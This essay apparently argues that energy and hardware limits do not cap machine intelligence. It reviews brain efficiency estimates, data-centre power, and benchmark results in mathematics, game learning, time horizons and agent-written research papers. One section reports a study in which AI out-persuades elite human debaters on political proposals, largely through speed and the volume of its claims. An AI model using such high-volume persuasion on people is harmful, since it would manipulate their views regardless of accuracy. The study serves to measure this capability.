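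Work on neurons gives some support to each side. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that a neuron uses more than 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and Levy and Calvert later gave a gap of the same size. However, Levy and colleagues attributed 99.998 per cent of the energy to communication within the neuron. Excluding that, they predicted that one part of the computation comes close to the physical limit. Communication's share depends heavily on what counts as computation, and in Levy and Calvert's later budget for the cortex it is about 97 per cent.

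Cannell has since clarified that he means conventional computers, which erase information as they work. That restriction removes much of the disagreement. The brain can use millions of times more energy than the absolute minimum and still be difficult to beat with ordinary wires and irreversible operations. How difficult is still unknown, because it depends on how precise synapses need to be and how much of the brain's wiring a different design could avoid.

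Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, his argument limits only how much a machine can do per joule. A machine as efficient as the brain could do 1,000 times as many operations per second if it ran on 20 kilowatts instead of the brain's 20 watts. Cannell says his argument does not rule out machines surpassing people.

### The energy argument against superintelligence

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argued that a machine more intelligent than people would need more energy than a highly industrialised country has available. They started from the power of one human brain and scaled it up to account for the much lower efficiency of computers. They then scaled it up again because they thought a superintelligence would have to outperform a large population, since societies advance through the work of many people together.

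*AHaH Computing* (2014) describes an IBM simulation of 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, about the scale of a cat's cortex. It ran on 147,456 processors, which would draw 2.9 megawatts at 20 watts each. Scaling this up to simulate a human cortex in real time gives more than 7 gigawatts, or 350 million times the power of a brain. A million of these human-scale simulations would need 7,000 terawatts, about 350 times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources.

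Nearly all of this comes from the assumption that an intelligent machine must simulate neurons on general-purpose computers. The result varies by ten orders of magnitude depending on the method.

| Way to match one human brain or cortex | Power |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s on Ironwood chips at peak efficiency | 240 watts |
| Scaled up from IBM's simulation | 7 gigawatts |
| Scaled up from the detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 1.7 terawatts |

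The last figure assumes that Fugaku drew its usual power of about 30 megawatts while taking 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity in 9 million neurons, and that energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It is a fair estimate of the energy a detailed copy would use with that hardware and software, but not of what other designs would need.

The population multiplier is doubtful too. Science depends on many people, partly because each person can learn only a small part of what is known and takes years to learn it. A machine can copy what it has learned to other machines in minutes. It might still need many copies working in parallel, but there is no reason to expect one for every member of a society. Stiefel and Coggan also limit their conclusion to current computer architectures, and mention imitating biology and other new technologies as possible ways around the energy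 limit. Their argument is therefore strongest against detailed simulation of whole populations of brains, which few AI developers are attempting.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). Its capacity is about 946 megawatts, roughly as much power as 47 million brains use. If systems as efficient as Ironwood's used all of that power, they could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second at their peak. This equals 4 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 40,000 at Carlsmith's high estimate of 10^17. Cooling and idle processors would lower these numbers, and the hardware would still need suitable software. But energy alone does not rule out a machine with far more processing power than a person.

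Efficiency is the amount of work done per joule, while capability is the range and difficulty of the work that a system can do. A cyclist uses roughly a twentieth of the energy that a car needs to travel a kilometre, but the car is faster and can carry more. Power consumption is not a reliable guide to efficiency, because it leaves out how long a task takes. A person's brain uses 72 kilojoules while thinking about a problem for an hour. A 1,000-watt chip uses 10 kilojoules if it solves the same problem in 10 seconds, but 50 times as much energy as the brain if it needs an hour.

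Training uses a lot of energy before a model does any useful work. By the age of about 32, a person's brain has used 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate that RAND cited in 2025, would take at least 33 gigawatt-hours at Ironwood's peak efficiency, which is about the energy that 6,000 such brains have used. But a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If 6,000 copies each do as much useful work as one adult, the training energy per copy at that efficiency is about the same as the energy one person's brain has used by age 32.

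## Test results of AI systems against people

AI systems now outperform leading experts at some cognitive tasks and fall well short of them at others. The clearest shortfalls are in open-ended work, where the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically. These failures are weak evidence of a hardware limit, since some of the systems that failed had money and computing time left over.

### What a test result can prove

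In its broadest form, the last step of the four-step argument is that no machine can exceed people at any cognitive task. One sound counterexample is enough to refute this. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue arguably provided one in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

A defender of the argument can fall back on the claim that no machine can match people at everything. A single test result can't settle this, because a machine that succeeds at one task might fail at the next, and a failure shows only what one system could do when it was tested.

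A test result is a sound counterexample only if the people were skilled and tried hard, the machine had not already seen the answers, and the score measures the ability in question. Many famous results meet only some of these conditions.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

Epoch AI tests AI models on FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check.

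When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved three of the 48 problems, or 6.25 per cent, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13 per cent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* put OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, at 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

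Astra was tested on a corrected version of the test, so its score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two of the original problems, one of them in the program that graded the answers. Some early models may therefore have been slightly better than their scores indicate. But scores on the original problems had already risen sixfold, so the corrections cannot account for most of the progress.

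A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on the 20 withheld problems. GPT-5.4 Pro instead did better on them, solving 55 per cent compared with 25 per cent of the other 28, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

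There is no human score to compare these scores with. Each problem comes from a specialist who knows how to solve it, so a correct answer matches what one specialist can do in one field. The problems come from many fields, so few mathematicians, if any, could solve nearly all of them, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a player learns something new. Players get a simple turn-based game without instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up.

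ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9 per cent with another. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long.

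The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves.

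The choice of harness, the software around a model, had already made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained. The model was the same in both cases, so a poor score can reflect the harness as well as the model.

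With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It still does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view among independent researchers, who say Astra's records depend on heavy optimisation of its prompts.

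### Persuasion against champions

The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 came from ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included four world debating champions. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A computer assigned the partners at random, and a chat about a neutral topic served as the control.

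| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the result in the last row, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

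Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The claims' accuracy made little difference.

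That explanation also suggests that the AI's lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, which the study did not test. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time, and people speak several times faster.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

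The persuasion result is a stronger counterexample to a universal limit on machine intelligence than the mathematics scores, because the human opponents were excellent and well paid and the AI could not have looked up the outcome. However, text chats with strangers are a narrow part of human persuasion.

### Longer tasks and higher reliability

A system that wins a 14-minute conversation may still be unable to do a day's work unaided. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The curve has roughly the form

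chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the curve of success rate against task length, which can then be extended to higher success rates.

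| Required success rate | Task length, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more short tasks, and that one faulty task could distort the result. Still, the table shows why one model can seem both impressive and unreliable. A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer who checks every result, but not to a company that sends the results straight to its customers.

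Accumulating slips do not fully explain why Mythos has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3. If it had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 5 hours. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again, or taking a majority vote, would help only with the mixed cases.

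METR takes its human completion times only from people who succeeded, so the time horizon does not compare a model's failure rate with a person's. The professionals were also new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster.

Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts forecasts of very rapid progress, thinks benchmarks such as METR's greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff. Models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By Naam's account, a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, which would leave a three- to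 fourfold gap. Messier tasks could plausibly account for the rest.

METR's own update of the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar trend, and its title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring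 philosophical arguments.

### Research papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined this weakness in detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, with access to the web and GPUs for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

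The agents' two papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis and his team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck at that stage. Instead, the agents had trouble deciding what to do. They began with sensible ideas, much like the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few ways for a model to detect that its data had changed, saw them fail, and wrote a paper claiming that no such method would work.

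The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could submit drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It made many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents, because judging research would again be easier than producing it. The experiment cannot show that AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

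The sample was very small, only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The comparison also lacks a human control, since the original researchers worked for months with far more GPU time and nobody gave a human team the same six days.

However, more resources would probably not have saved these papers. Both agents stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent, and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments more than to their number. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

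### Learning from fewer examples

People also learn language from at least a thousand times fewer words than a large language model reads, according to an estimate that Xie and Alanwar cite.

Part of that gap reflects how companies choose to train their models. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that the winning models did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered grammar and basic understanding, and a model can pass them without having a person's knowledge or conversational ability. Entrants could also train on the same text many times, using extra computing to make up for scarce data.

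A network can learn some words from even less data. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its command of language was far below a two-year-old's, but the video covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours.

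Counting only words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 10^7 bits a second, the retina sends about 70 terabytes in that time, more than the roughly 40 terabytes in 10 trillion tokens of text. But successive moments of vision are mostly alike, so the figure overstates how much a child can learn from them. Children born blind also learn to speak, so vision cannot fully explain how children learn language.

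On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned new games with fewer actions than people needed. A model that needed huge amounts of data to acquire its general abilities can evidently still learn a particular task quickly. People also draw on years of experience when they learn a new game, though they have read much less text than the model.

### What sceptics say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while AI systems need far more, because people have a model of how the world works that lets them predict the results of an action before trying it.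 He proposed that machines learn such a model largely by watching, for instance from video, and use it to plan.

LeCun objects to the method, and the system he proposes would also be a set of artificial neural networks running on the same kinds of chip as a language model. Naam argues that benchmarks represent real work poorly, and Kirgis and colleagues' criticism is about judgement and creativity. Gary Marcus's remark about "dumb neurons" is closer to an argument about parts, but the units in an artificial network are software, and a programmer can make them more complicated without changing the chip.

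Critics of current methods can also be wrong about how far those methods will go. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos was within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks in 2030. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, was 2028.
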